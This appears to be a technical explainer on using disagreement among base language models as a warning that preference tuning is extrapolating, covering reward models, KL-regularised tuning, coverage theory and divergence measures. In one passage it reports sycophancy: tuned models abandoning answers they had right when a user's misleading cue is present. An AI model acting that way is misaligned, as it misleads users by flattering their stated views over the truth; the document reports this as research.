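# Disagreement among base models as a warning that preference tuning is extrapolating

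## What is the proposed warning, and what does one need to know to follow it?

Preference tuning is the stage of training in which developers use recorded choices between pairs of answers to shape how a language model answers. These choices cover a tiny part of what people will later ask. The tuned model answers everything else just as fluently, and nothing in an answer shows whether the recorded choices had any bearing on it. One proposed warning sign is wide disagreement among several base models given the same prompt. Base models are language models that have been pretrained on text but have not yet had any instruction or preference tuning.

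Few collections of comparisons are likely to contain the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare Llama and Gemma, the open model families of Meta and Google. In the versions tuned to follow instructions, Llama most strongly favours "Freedom" relative to Gemma, and "Love" is among the words Gemma most strongly favours relative to Llama. The split is already present in the pretrained models. Across 54 such questions, half about the best thing and half about the worst, the pretrained Llama ranks nouns of agency (success, ability) higher as answers to "the best" than the pretrained Gemma does, while Gemma ranks nouns of communion (love, friendship) higher. The pattern reverses for "the worst".

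The proposal turns such splits into a procedure:

1. Take several base models.
2. Give each the same prompt and record the probabilities it assigns to possible answers.
3. Compute how far those probabilities diverge from model to model.
4. Treat high divergence as a sign that preference tuning has little to go on at that prompt.

Developers could then collect more comparisons there, or make the tuned model more cautious. A related idea is to combine the base models, by averaging or stacking them, instead of only comparing them. Steps 1 to 3 are arithmetic, but step 4 is a claim about how tuning works, and judging it requires some technical background.

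### From text to preferences

In pretraining, a model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, so a base model already defines a distribution over answers, both good and bad.

Suitable sets of base models exist. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) added 45 pretraining runs of the small Pythia models to the five older ones, giving ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size differ only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. Llama and Gemma differ in far more than a seed, so a gap between them has many possible causes. Some recent base models also don't quite fit the description "before any tuning". The makers of Qwen2.5 used earlier instruction-tuned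 Qwen models to filter its pretraining text and to write some of it, as *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) points out.

Each record of preference data holds a prompt x, the answer y⁺ that a judge preferred and the answer y⁻ that the judge rejected, where the judge is a person or another model. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty about preferences, uses training sets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 records, and some of its models start from ones that other developers had trained on about 26 million records. Human judgements on that scale are expensive. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, estimate that 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, would take more than four years of full-time work.

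A reward model converts the records into scores. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for an answer y to a prompt x. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

p(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance that the judge prefers y. If y leads by one point, the chance is about 73%, and if it leads by three, about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

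The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to one prompt changes nothing. Two reward models can therefore score the same answer very differently and still rank every pair of answers the same way. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) had to address this in *Helping or Herding?* before they could compare reward models, so they added a training term that pulls the two scores in each recorded pair toward a sum of zero.

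Finally, developers tune the language model itself, which at this stage goes by the name of policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method, they look for the policy π that maximises

average r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting model, typically a base model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers, and λ sets the price of moving away from it. The KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) measures how much more probable, on a logarithmic scale and on average, the tuned policy makes its own answers than the starting model did:

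KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], summed over all answers y

It is zero when the two models are identical. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, applies the same trade-off directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In both methods, the ideal result is the starting model's distribution reweighted by reward, so outputs the starting model favoured stay favoured unless a difference in reward counteracts this.

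Base models matter here because, if the preference comparisons give no useful training signal at some prompt, the tuned model's behaviour there should depend heavily on which base model its developers started from. Base models that diverge would then produce tuned models that diverge. This supports inferring divergence from missing data, but the warning relies on the reverse inference, which is much less reliable.

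### What "little to go on" means

Extrapolation is behaviour on prompts or answers unlike those in the preference data. Gleave and Irving trained reward models on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) studies the same situation in whole language models. It tunes the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on preferences from one domain when the target is another. Answers can also become unfamiliar during tuning, because raising the average score can move the policy toward kinds of answer that no judge compared.

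Extrapolation often goes well, but it becomes worrying when the preference data leave behaviour on a prompt underdetermined, meaning that several models fit the data equally well but behave differently on that prompt. For example, two reward models might match the same judges on summaries but rank "Love" and "Freedom" in opposite orders.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) provides an unusually clean case, though it uses ordinary training examples instead of preferences. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small models, identical except for the seed, on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but never gave the models the cities' coordinates. They then fine-tuned every model to find the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. The four cities in a training example were either all in the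 Americas or all in the rest of the world. On new questions of the same sort, the median model scored 89%. On questions that mixed the two regions, scores ranged from 7% to 50%, even though the models that failed had fitted the training task as well as those that did better. When seven of the models were fine-tuned again with different seeds, their scores changed much less, except for models near the borderline. The fine-tuning data therefore didn't settle how a model would answer the mixed questions, and performance on them depended mainly on the pretraining seed. This toy experiment tells us little about how often anything similar happens in large chat models.

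One also needs to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. For example, we don't know how the judges would compare "Love" and "Freedom" because nobody has asked them yet. Aleatoric uncertainty remains no matter how much we know. For example, when two summaries are equally good, judges pick between them more or less at random.

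An average probability can hide whether models agree. Suppose two reward models both put the chance that judges prefer answer A at 50%. They agree that the choice is a coin flip, which is aleatoric uncertainty. If one model instead puts the chance at 95% and the other at 5%, the average is still 50%, but at least one model is badly wrong, and a few hundred judgements would show which. This is why it is useful to compare models instead of looking at how widely one model spreads its probability. If all the base models divide their probability evenly between "Love" and "Freedom", the divergence is zero.

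One problem with applying this to base models is that, as Gleave and Irving remark, a pretrained language model's uncertainty is about next-token prediction. Its probabilities describe how a text is likely to continue, while preference data are about which answer a judge prefers. Base models can therefore disagree about how a text will continue even when it is obvious which answer a judge would prefer.

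### Three disagreements that are easy to confuse

Much of the relevant research measures disagreement between models, but rarely the kind the proposal is about. An experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues illustrates the differences. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, from scratch with different seeds. For each task, they then fine-tuned every copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size.

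The proposal would compare the five pretrained models as they stood before fine-tuning. This is disagreement among untouched base models.

Eisenstein and colleagues compared the models after fine-tuning, using what they call a pretrain ensemble, a set of reward models that come from different pretraining runs but are trained on the same comparisons. Disagreement within the ensemble shows how much the choice of base model still matters after training on the preference data. Christian and colleagues describe an example from outside the laboratory, in which one developer used the same preference data to build reward models on Gemma and Llama. For the "greatest thing" question, the Gemma reward model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama one to variants of "Freedom".

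A finetune ensemble is a set of reward models that all come from a single pretraining run. Its members take little compute to train, but they tend to resemble one another. Gleave and Irving built such ensembles and found that disagreement among the members correlated only weakly with their errors, with a rank correlation of 0.36 at best. Using disagreement to choose which comparisons to collect worked no better than choosing at random. They suspected that the shared pretraining was the cause, and suggested training multiple language models instead. Their suggestion is probably the closest precedent for the present proposal, although they meant to fine-tune several base models and then compare the results.

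Most of the evidence is about pretrain ensembles and finetune ensembles. The work of Christian and colleagues is a partial exception, since it finds the same lean in untouched models and in the reward models built on their families. But it covers only a few broad categories of value words, which is not enough to support a warning about individual prompts. No published study appears to have tested the whole proposal. Such a test would measure divergence among untouched base models on many prompts, tune on known preference data, and then check whether the high-divergence prompts were the ones the data had left open.

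The closest thing to such a test uses released models. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI a very large set of requests that force a trade-off between two values. They then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the company's published specification of how its models should behave. All five failed together on 1.1% of randomly drawn requests and on 5.1% of requests where they disagreed strongly. One would expect at least one of several varied answers to pass, so failure by all five suggests a fault in the specification itself. The researchers found contradictory and ambiguous principles behind such cases.

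This is encouraging for the general idea that disagreement points to gaps in guidance, but the setup differed considerably from the proposed one. All the models had been extensively tuned, and the gaps were in a written document rather than a set of comparisons. The grading was also rough, because the three grader models agreed with each other only about 70% of the time.

### Two ways a warning can fail

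A false alarm occurs when base models diverge on a prompt for which the preference data already determine the aspects of the response that matter. For example, given only a question, one base model may answer it while another continues with more questions, as if the text were an exam paper. This divergence is large, but comparisons that consistently favour direct answers would resolve it. Base models may also prefer different names for the hero of a bedtime story, a difference that need not matter to any judge. False alarms lead to some wasted labelling and needless caution.

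A missed case is worse, because low disagreement invites confidence. The warning misses a case when base models agree but the data still leave the tuned behaviour open, or when tuning makes all the models behave badly. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* shows how this could happen. It studies how models change an answer in response to a misleading cue in the prompt, such as the user's own opinion. Base models almost never do this. In one model family whose developers released the intermediate stages, cues flipped 5.3% of the answers the model otherwise had right in the base model, and 57.7% after fine-tuning on example answers, before preference tuning had begun. A comparison of several base models on such prompts could therefore show them all resisting the cues, with no sign that tuning would change this.

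Similar outputs can also hide differences that matter later. Yang and Park found that a model that had generalised well and two that had generalised badly already gave the same most likely next token about 81% of the time. Training the bad models to imitate the good one's outputs raised the agreement slightly but left their scores on the mixed questions at the floor. Copying the good model's internal representation of the cities raised those scores to about 28%. The deciding difference was in the representation, and comparing answers does not detect it.

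## What do preference data leave open, and what fills the gap?

An exact formula describes how reward reweights the base model's distribution. It separates what the base model contributes to a tuned answer from what the preference data contribute, so we can use it to work out when disagreement between base models should matter.

### The tuned policy

Take one prompt and drop it from the notation. A policy is then a list of probabilities π(y), one per possible answer, adding up to one. Developers want the list that maximises

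Σ π(y) · r(y) − λ · Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for finding a maximum under a constraint. One adds the term ν · (Σ π(y) − 1) and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r(y) − λ · (log[π(y) / π₀(y)] + 1) + ν = 0

Rearranging gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/λ + a constant, and the constant is the same for every answer. Now write β for 1/λ, exponentiate, and put the prompt back:

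π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. A large β means that moving away from the starting model is cheap.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) shows that for any policy π, the objective equals λ · log Z(x) − λ · KL(π ‖ π*). The only maximum is therefore π*, and every other policy falls short by λ times its divergence from π*. In practice, training only approximates π*.

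π₀ is usually a base model that has been fine-tuned on example answers, so a base model's leanings enter the formula only if they persist through that fine-tuning. The preference for agency or communion words that Christian and colleagues measured persists, but resistance to misleading cues mostly disappears in the model family described earlier.

### The base model as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Bayes' rule gives a posterior by multiplying a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescaling the result. Here the starting model π₀ is the prior, exp(β · r) acts as the likelihood, and the tuned policy is the posterior.

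Their appendix gives a case where this reading is literally true. Suppose the reward of a text is the logarithm of the probability that it is inoffensive, and β is 1. Then exp(r) is that probability, and the tuned policy is the starting model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

On this reading, the evidence is uninformative if every answer to a prompt has the same reward. The likelihood is then flat and the posterior equals the prior, so the tuned model answers as the starting model would have.

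The analogy has limits. The prior is a distribution over answers, not a set of beliefs about what judges want. Korbak and colleagues also take the reward model as given, and they concede that their account doesn't yet explain some regularities in real tuning runs. The prior matters only because of the KL penalty. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, and the base model has no effect unless several answers tie for the top score.

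### The odds between two answers

Z(x) is awkward to compute, but it cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, state the result:

log[π*(y|x) / π*(y′|x)] = log[π₀(y|x) / π₀(y′|x)] + β · [r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]

In words, the tuned log-odds are the base log-odds plus β times the reward difference.

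Suppose base model A favours y over y′ by 4 to 1, base model B favours y′ over y by 4 to 1, and no other answers are possible. Developers tune both with the same reward model. If β times the reward difference is 3, tuning multiplies the odds of y by e³, or about 20. A's odds rise from 4 to about 80 and B's from 0.25 to about 5, so both tuned models strongly favour y, with probabilities of about 0.99 and 0.83, despite the base models' sharp disagreement. If the reward difference is 0, the probabilities stay at 0.8 and 0.2, and the tuned models disagree as much as the base models did.

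A shared reward never shrinks the gap in log-odds between A and B, which is log 16, or about 2.8, before and after tuning in both cases. When the reward difference is large, the probabilities converge only because both models are close to certainty, where the same gap in log-odds is a small difference in probability.

For B to end up favouring y, β times the reward difference must exceed log 4, or about 1.4. The penalty λ therefore determines how large a reward difference is needed to outweigh the starting model's probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this in a toy problem with two good answers, where the one with the higher reward (1 against 0.75) was less probable under the starting model. The formula predicts that the preferred answer switches at a λ of about 0.13. In their simulation, it switched as λ fell from 0.15 to 0.10.

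They also point out that a small difference in reward can outweigh a very large difference in base probability. With the penalty weight λ at 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer more than 10⁴³ times as probable as one that was equally likely under the base model. At that setting, the base odds matter only if the two rewards are almost exactly equal. Exact ties are common when a program marks answers right or wrong. But a reward model trained on preferences outputs a continuous score, so it will almost always score two answers differently, even if no comparison bears on them, and when the penalty is weak, that difference determines which answer the tuned model favors.

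### Each reward model extrapolates from its own base

This makes the assumption of a shared reward hard to keep. Developers often build the reward model from the same family of language models as the policy. If A and B each get a reward model of their own, trained on the same comparisons, the gap between the tuned models has two parts:

gap in tuned log-odds = gap in base log-odds + β · (gap in reward differences)

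Comparing base models measures only the first part. On prompts that the preference comparisons cover well, the two reward models should roughly agree, and the second part is small. On other prompts, the second part can be of any size and either positive or negative. It may reinforce the first part, as one would expect for "Love" and "Freedom", where the reward models lean the same way as their base models.

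*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example that helps explain why two reward models that fit the same comparisons can disagree. Three answers have two numerical features each: (1, 0) for the first, (½, ½) for the second and (0, 1) for the third. The reward is a weighted sum of the features. Judges compare only the first two answers, and their choices put the first 4.5 points ahead. The third answer differs from the second exactly as the second differs from the first, so a model with these features must score the third 4.5 points below the second, although nobody judged it.

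Now suppose a different base model represents the third answer as (1, 0), just like the first. Its reward model fits the same comparisons equally well but gives the third answer the same top score as the first. The representation inherited from pretraining therefore determines what those comparisons imply for the answer nobody compared. Yang and Park found the same pattern with their cities.

Developers often want this kind of extrapolation. Song and colleagues simulated 100 answers with 16 shared features and 10,000 comparisons, all among the first 50 answers. Both a reward-model method and direct preference optimization raised the probability of the best answer, which no comparison had included. When the researchers removed the shared features, so that no answer carried information about any other, direct preference optimization raised the average probability of the unseen answers regardless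 of their quality.

### Which answers the data must reach

Theorists study the same problem through coverage, which is how well the data represent the answers a policy gives. Let μ(y|x) be the probability that the data-collecting process produces answer y to prompt x, and π(y|x) the probability that the policy does. The basic measure of coverage is the maximum of π(y|x) / μ(y|x) over all prompts and answers. If a policy gives some answer 20% of the time and the data-collecting process produces it 0.1% of the time, the maximum is at least 200, and errors in judging that answer can count 200 times as much as they did in training.

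Song and colleagues show that different tuning methods need different amounts of coverage. Direct preference optimization needs global coverage, which limits the ratio between the probability that any possible policy gives an answer and the probability that the starting model gives it. Their proof uses a starting model that produces only two of three possible answers. A tuned policy can closely fit the comparisons between those two and still give some probability to the third. Global coverage is unrealistic for language because the limit can't be lower than the number of possible answers.

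Tuning with a separate reward model needs only local coverage, which limits the ratio only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting model. Local coverage is enough because this method computes the KL penalty on the policy's own answers, so the penalty grows as the policy moves away from the starting model. The guarantee assumes that judges follow the Bradley-Terry formula, that true and learned rewards stay within fixed bounds, that the compared answers come from the starting model, and that the reward model is accurate on average over such answers. Even under these assumptions, the local ratio can be exponentially large.

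A weaker condition asks only that the data cover the ideal policy. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, define a measure that comes close to turning "underdetermined" into a number:

D²(x, y) = the largest value of [g(x, y) − h(x, y)]² / (average of [g − h]² over the data)

Here g and h range over all pairs of candidate reward functions. D² is large when two candidates can nearly agree on the data but differ widely on this answer. If D² is small on average over the answers the ideal policy would give, a cautious learner's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of records. A matching lower bound shows that, at that rate, the shortfall must depend to some extent on how well the data cover the ideal policy. The main analysis assumes that the learner sees noisy numerical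 scores, that the true reward is among the candidates, and that the data come from the starting model. The same paper extends the results to Bradley-Terry comparisons.

*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a cautious learner that lets the base model alone fill the gap. It keeps a table of each answer's average score and subtracts a penalty that is larger for answers with fewer observations. All answers absent from the data get the same estimate and the same penalty, so the reward difference between any two of them is zero and their relative odds stay the same as in the base model. But such a table is useless for language, where nearly every answer is unseen. A neural reward model has to generalise, so the reward differences it assigns between unseen answers are guesses rather than zeros.

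The base model also affects which answers get into the data, because developers often sample the answers for comparison from the model they are tuning. According to *The Coverage Principle* (2025), placing enough probability on good answers is both necessary and sufficient for a pretrained model's later training to succeed. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) calculate how poor coverage increases the number of comparisons needed. In the worst case, a learner limited to comparisons between the starting model's answers needs a number proportional to 1/ε² to reach an error of ε. A learner that collects fresh comparisons from each updated model needs a number proportional to log(1/ε). Cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the first number by 100 but only doubles the second. These results assume Bradley-Terry judges,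 large enough batches, and a policy class that is linear in a fixed set of features and includes the ideal policy.

These theorems assume fixed features or a fixed set of candidate functions, which is a serious restriction here because two base models differ in exactly those. The theorems describe what one learner can learn from its data, but they don't predict where learners with different pretraining will diverge.

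### What comparisons leave open even with full coverage

A comparison records which answer won, but not by how much. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, illustrate this with two models and three prompts. The first model fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. The second makes small improvements on the other two prompts, worth 0.2 units each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the first is far better.

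The order of the answers would be enough to guide tuning if each answer could be perfected separately, but improving one can worsen another. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons during a run of direct preference optimization, 27% ended with a higher loss than they began with, even as the overall loss fell. The comparisons contain no information on whether those were the right ones to let worsen.

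*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) proves that even perfect preference data can be insufficient to find the best model that tuning could reach. In the paper's model of tuning, pretraining has already produced m fixed skills ("circuits"), and tuning only learns which skill to use for which prompt. There are far more prompts than skills or internal representations, so a model can't pick the ideal skill for each prompt. The learning algorithm has unlimited access to a flawless judge, which can compare any two skills' answers to any prompt. Even so, for every pretrained model and every learning algorithm, there is some goal on which the best reachable model outperforms the learned one by a factor of order √m.

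This worst-case result shows that a bad goal exists, but not that bad goals are common. It also doesn't apply if judges choose at random in exactly the way the standard Bradley-Terry formula describes. In that case, how often they pick each answer shows how strong their preference is, and enough such data makes the optimum recoverable. The theorem does hold, with the larger factor m, under a variant of the formula in which the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two answers' values.

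So how much the theorem matters in practice depends on whether judges' inconsistency tracks the strength of their preferences. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that it does. Nearly everyone would choose correct medical advice over dangerous advice, and nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling error over the same answer with one. The win rates are about the same, even though the medical choice matters far more. Real datasets also usually contain only one comparison of each pair, which isn't enough to estimate a win rate.

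People who were asked how much they would pay for the better answer, on more than 25,000 pairs, gave amounts that didn't follow the distribution Bradley-Terry implies. This seems a fair objection to treating reward differences as measures of importance, though stated willingness to pay is itself a flawed measure. Numerical ratings offer a solution in theory. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi cite a result that a number of ratings that grows only with the square of log m is enough to keep the loss within a constant factor.

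Comparing base models can't detect this kind of gap, because it concerns trade-offs between prompts and can exist even when all the base models agree on the answer to each prompt.

### Four cases

At the level of a single prompt, base models may agree or disagree, and the preference data may or may not settle the matter.

| | Data settle the matter | Data leave it open |
|---|---|---|
| **Bases agree** | Asked for the capital of France, every base model favours "Paris", and judges consistently reward correct answers. | Asked whether two medicines interact, every base model sounds confident, as medical websites do. No judge has compared a confident answer with a cautious one on such questions. |
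| **Bases disagree** | Asked for a summary, one base model copies the opening sentence and another condenses the text. Thousands of comparisons favour condensing. | Asked for the greatest thing ever, one base model leans toward "Love" and another toward "Freedom". Few comparisons, if any, bear on the choice. |

In the summary case, which is the earlier calculation with a reward difference of 3, the base models start far apart, but tuning brings both to the same answer. Base models can therefore disagree even when the preference data determine the answer.

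For the medicines, suppose both base models favour the confident answer by 4 to 1, so their divergence is zero. In other comparisons, judges preferred answers that were both confident and accurate. A's reward model has learned to reward confidence and B's to reward accuracy, which here favours caution. If β times the reward difference is +2 for A and −2 for B, the tuned models give the confident answer with probabilities of about 0.97 and 0.35. So disagreement between base models isn't necessary for the tuned models to disagree, either. Base models trained on much the same text may often agree in this way for reasons unrelated to the judges.

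A warning sign can be useful without being necessary or sufficient. How useful it is depends on how often real prompts fall into each cell of the table, which the formulas don't determine.

### Disagreement that survives tuning

A closer indicator would be the disagreement that remains after several base models are trained on the same preference data with the same settings. Provided the models fit the data equally well, this matches the definition of underdetermined behaviour almost word for word. It also relates directly to D². Each reward model in a pretrain ensemble is one candidate function that fits the data, so a wide spread of scores at a new prompt is direct evidence that such functions can differ there. The next-token probabilities of an untouched base model are not candidate reward functions.

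Disagreement between reward models about the difference between two answers is a better sign of missing data than disagreement between tuned policies. Suppose judges have compared y and y′ many times and only slightly prefer y, so that β times the reward difference is 0.5 under both reward models. If the base models' odds of choosing y over y′ are 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, the tuned policies choose y with probabilities of about 0.87 and 0.29. The policies still disagree, but more comparisons wouldn't help, because the reward models already agree that the preference is slight. Disagreement between policies shows that the choice of base model still affects what users get, whatever the cause.

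Even this indicator misses cases where all the reward models make the same wrong prediction, and it doesn't capture trade-offs between prompts. It also requires tuning every base model before comparing the results, which takes a lot of compute. The original proposal avoids this tuning, but it works only if disagreement among the untuned base models predicts the disagreement that remains after tuning.

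## How can disagreement between models be measured on a single prompt?

Testing whether disagreement among base models predicts the disagreement that remains after tuning requires measuring both. Several measures exist, and they can rank the same prompts differently. The measures a developer can use depend on how much of each model they can see.

| Measure | What one must be able to see |
|---|---|
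| Jensen-Shannon divergence | Every model's probabilities over the same set of answers |
| Mixture-weighted log ratio | Two models' probabilities over the same tokens |
| Cross-model perplexity | One model's written answer, and a second model's probability for each token of it |
| Similarity of sampled answers | Only the text of the answers |
| Variance or rank correlation of reward scores | Scores from reward models already trained on preference data |

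The first four could all work on untouched base models, but the fifth can't.

### Splitting entropy in two

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) · log₂ p(y)

It is 0 bits when one answer is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin flip. To compare several models, average their distributions into a single distribution p̄ and split its entropy:

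H(p̄) = average entropy of the models + Jensen-Shannon divergence

The divergence also equals the average KL divergence from the models to p̄. It therefore can't be negative, and as *CUSP* (2026) points out, it is zero only when all the models assign identical probabilities.

Suppose two models answer a yes/no question, one giving "yes" a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.05. The average is 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit. Each model's own entropy is only 0.29 bits, which leaves 0.71 bits of disagreement. If both models instead give "yes" a probability of 0.5, the total is again 1 bit, but each model's own entropy is also 1 bit and the disagreement is zero.

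Researchers commonly call the first part, the average entropy, aleatoric uncertainty and the second part epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, traces this reading to work from 2018. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) explain in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* that this reading overstates aleatoric uncertainty, because the average entropy also includes uncertainty about facts that none of the models know. For example, if both models give a probability of 0.5 to the claim that some medieval bridge had five arches, their ignorance counts as aleatoric, even though a history book would give the answer.

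Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, question this measure. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists some of the objections. One is that the divergence isn't largest under complete ignorance. It is only 0.28 bits if a large set of models spreads evenly over every probability from 0 to 1, but 1 bit if half the models are certain of "yes" and half of "no". Another is that the divergence for a given gap in probability depends on where the gap falls. Models at 45% and 55% diverge by 0.007 bits, and models at 5% and 15% by 0.021 bits. This second objection seems weaker, since going from 5% to 15% triples the probability. Using the variance of the models' probabilities instead would avoid it, since the variance is 0.0025 for both pairs.

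The divergence also depends on the number of models. With K equally weighted models it can't exceed log₂ K, which is 1 bit for two models and about 2.3 for five. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues multiply by K/(K − 1) to make sets of different sizes roughly comparable. This correction works best when the models' predictions are similar.

They prefer the geometric spread, which averages the models' log-probabilities instead of their probabilities, rescales the result into a distribution, and takes the average KL divergence from that distribution to each model. For the 0.95 and 0.05 pair, it is 1.20 bits. The geometric spread equals the difference between the models' average log loss and the lower log loss of the combined prediction, so it is directly linked to error, unlike the Jensen-Shannon divergence. But it has no upper limit, and one model that nearly rules out an answer can dominate it.

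### Next tokens or whole answers

All these formulas need a set of possible answers. The easiest choice is the set of possible next tokens, since a model outputs a full distribution over them at each step. But agreement on the first token may be weak evidence of agreement on the rest of the answer.

In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that combining probabilities token by token can give very different results from combining the probabilities of whole completions. They gave the older model GPT-2 the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and looked for completions that were probable under both. Multiplying the two probabilities token by token favoured vague completions such as "a great guy.", because words like "a" fit either prompt. Multiplying the probabilities of whole completions favoured ones like "Carl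 Sagan." Across 200 completions, the whole-completion scores correlated at 0.96 with GPT-2's own probabilities after "My favorite physicist and author is", while the token-by-token scores correlated at 0.09. Two base models could likewise agree on "The greatest thing is" and disagree only on the next word.

Nobody can sum over all possible strings, so comparing whole answers requires a short list of candidates or a sample. The same answer can also appear as different strings, such as "Love" and "It's love, of course". *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) therefore groups answers with the same meaning, adds up the probability in each group, and splits the entropy over groups instead of strings.

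How responses are grouped determines what counts as disagreement. If two base models give the hero of a bedtime story different names, the difference counts under a fine grouping but not under a coarse one ("a story about a brave child"). Ideally the groups would match the distinctions judges care about, but those distinctions are partly unknown on a prompt the preference data never covered.

### Finding the words behind a gap

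A divergence gives one number for the prompt and doesn't show which answers contribute most to it. To find those answers, Christian and colleagues scored all of the roughly 85,500 tokens that the Llama and Gemma vocabularies share. If the first model assigns probability p to a token and the second assigns it q, the obvious score is log q − log p.

In practice, junk swamps this score. Suppose p is one in a trillion and q is one in a hundred million. The log ratio is 9.2, although neither model would ever produce the token. A word that goes from 10% to 50% scores only 1.6. The mixture-weighted log ratio fixes this by multiplying by the average of the two probabilities:

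½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

The junk token now scores about 0.00000005 and the word 0.48.

Christian and colleagues tested the measure on a model they had changed in a known way. They fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer questions like the "greatest thing" one with any of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", then compared it with the original on nine held-out questions. Four of eight candidate scores placed all ten words in the top ten, including the mixture-weighted ratio but not the raw ratio. When the test prompts lacked the chat formatting used in the fine-tuning, the mixture-weighted ratio tied with a version weighted by q alone. The researchers chose the mixture-weighted ratio because swapping the two models only flips its sign.

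This test was easy because both models had the same tokenizer, the answers were single words, and the fine-tuning was heavy enough that the altered model always gave one of the ten words. The list is messier when the models come from different families. For the "greatest thing" question, the tokens that most favour the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B over Gemma 2 2B include the fragments "Un", "Cur" and "Har". The token that most favours Gemma is the pair of asterisks that starts bold text, ahead of "Love". A reader can skip such entries, but a divergence computed over all tokens includes them.

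### Scoring another model's answer

Cross-model perplexity needs just one written answer. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have one model write the answer and then run a second model over it once, recording the probability p₂ that the second model assigns to each of the T tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p₂(token))

In one example, Llama-3-8B answers that the US entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5-7B gives "1942" a low probability, so the answer has high perplexity under that model.

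In the earlier yes/no example, the first model answers "yes" and the second gives that answer a probability of 0.05, so the perplexity is 20. For the two models that both give 0.5, the perplexity is 2, which is above the minimum of 1 even though they agree perfectly. This happens because perplexity mixes disagreement with the ordinary unpredictability of the answer. A made-up name in a story, for example, will have high perplexity under any model. One could correct for this by subtracting the first model's log-perplexity on the same answer from the second's, but that requires access to the first model's probabilities too.

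Averaging over tokens also dilutes the effect of a single decisive word. If a model gives fifty tokens a probability of 0.9 each and one token a probability of 0.001, the perplexity is 1.27, compared with 1.11 without the improbable token.

Gorbett and Jana note that the measure can penalise an unfamiliar phrasing of an answer to which the second model would otherwise give high probability. They find cross-model entropy, the second model's average entropy at the same positions, more robust to this. But it measures the second model's uncertainty rather than its disagreement with the first. Both measures also assume that the second model is the better guide to what is correct, and there is no reason to assume this of either base model when one leans toward "Love" and the other toward "Freedom".

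### Comparing samples of text

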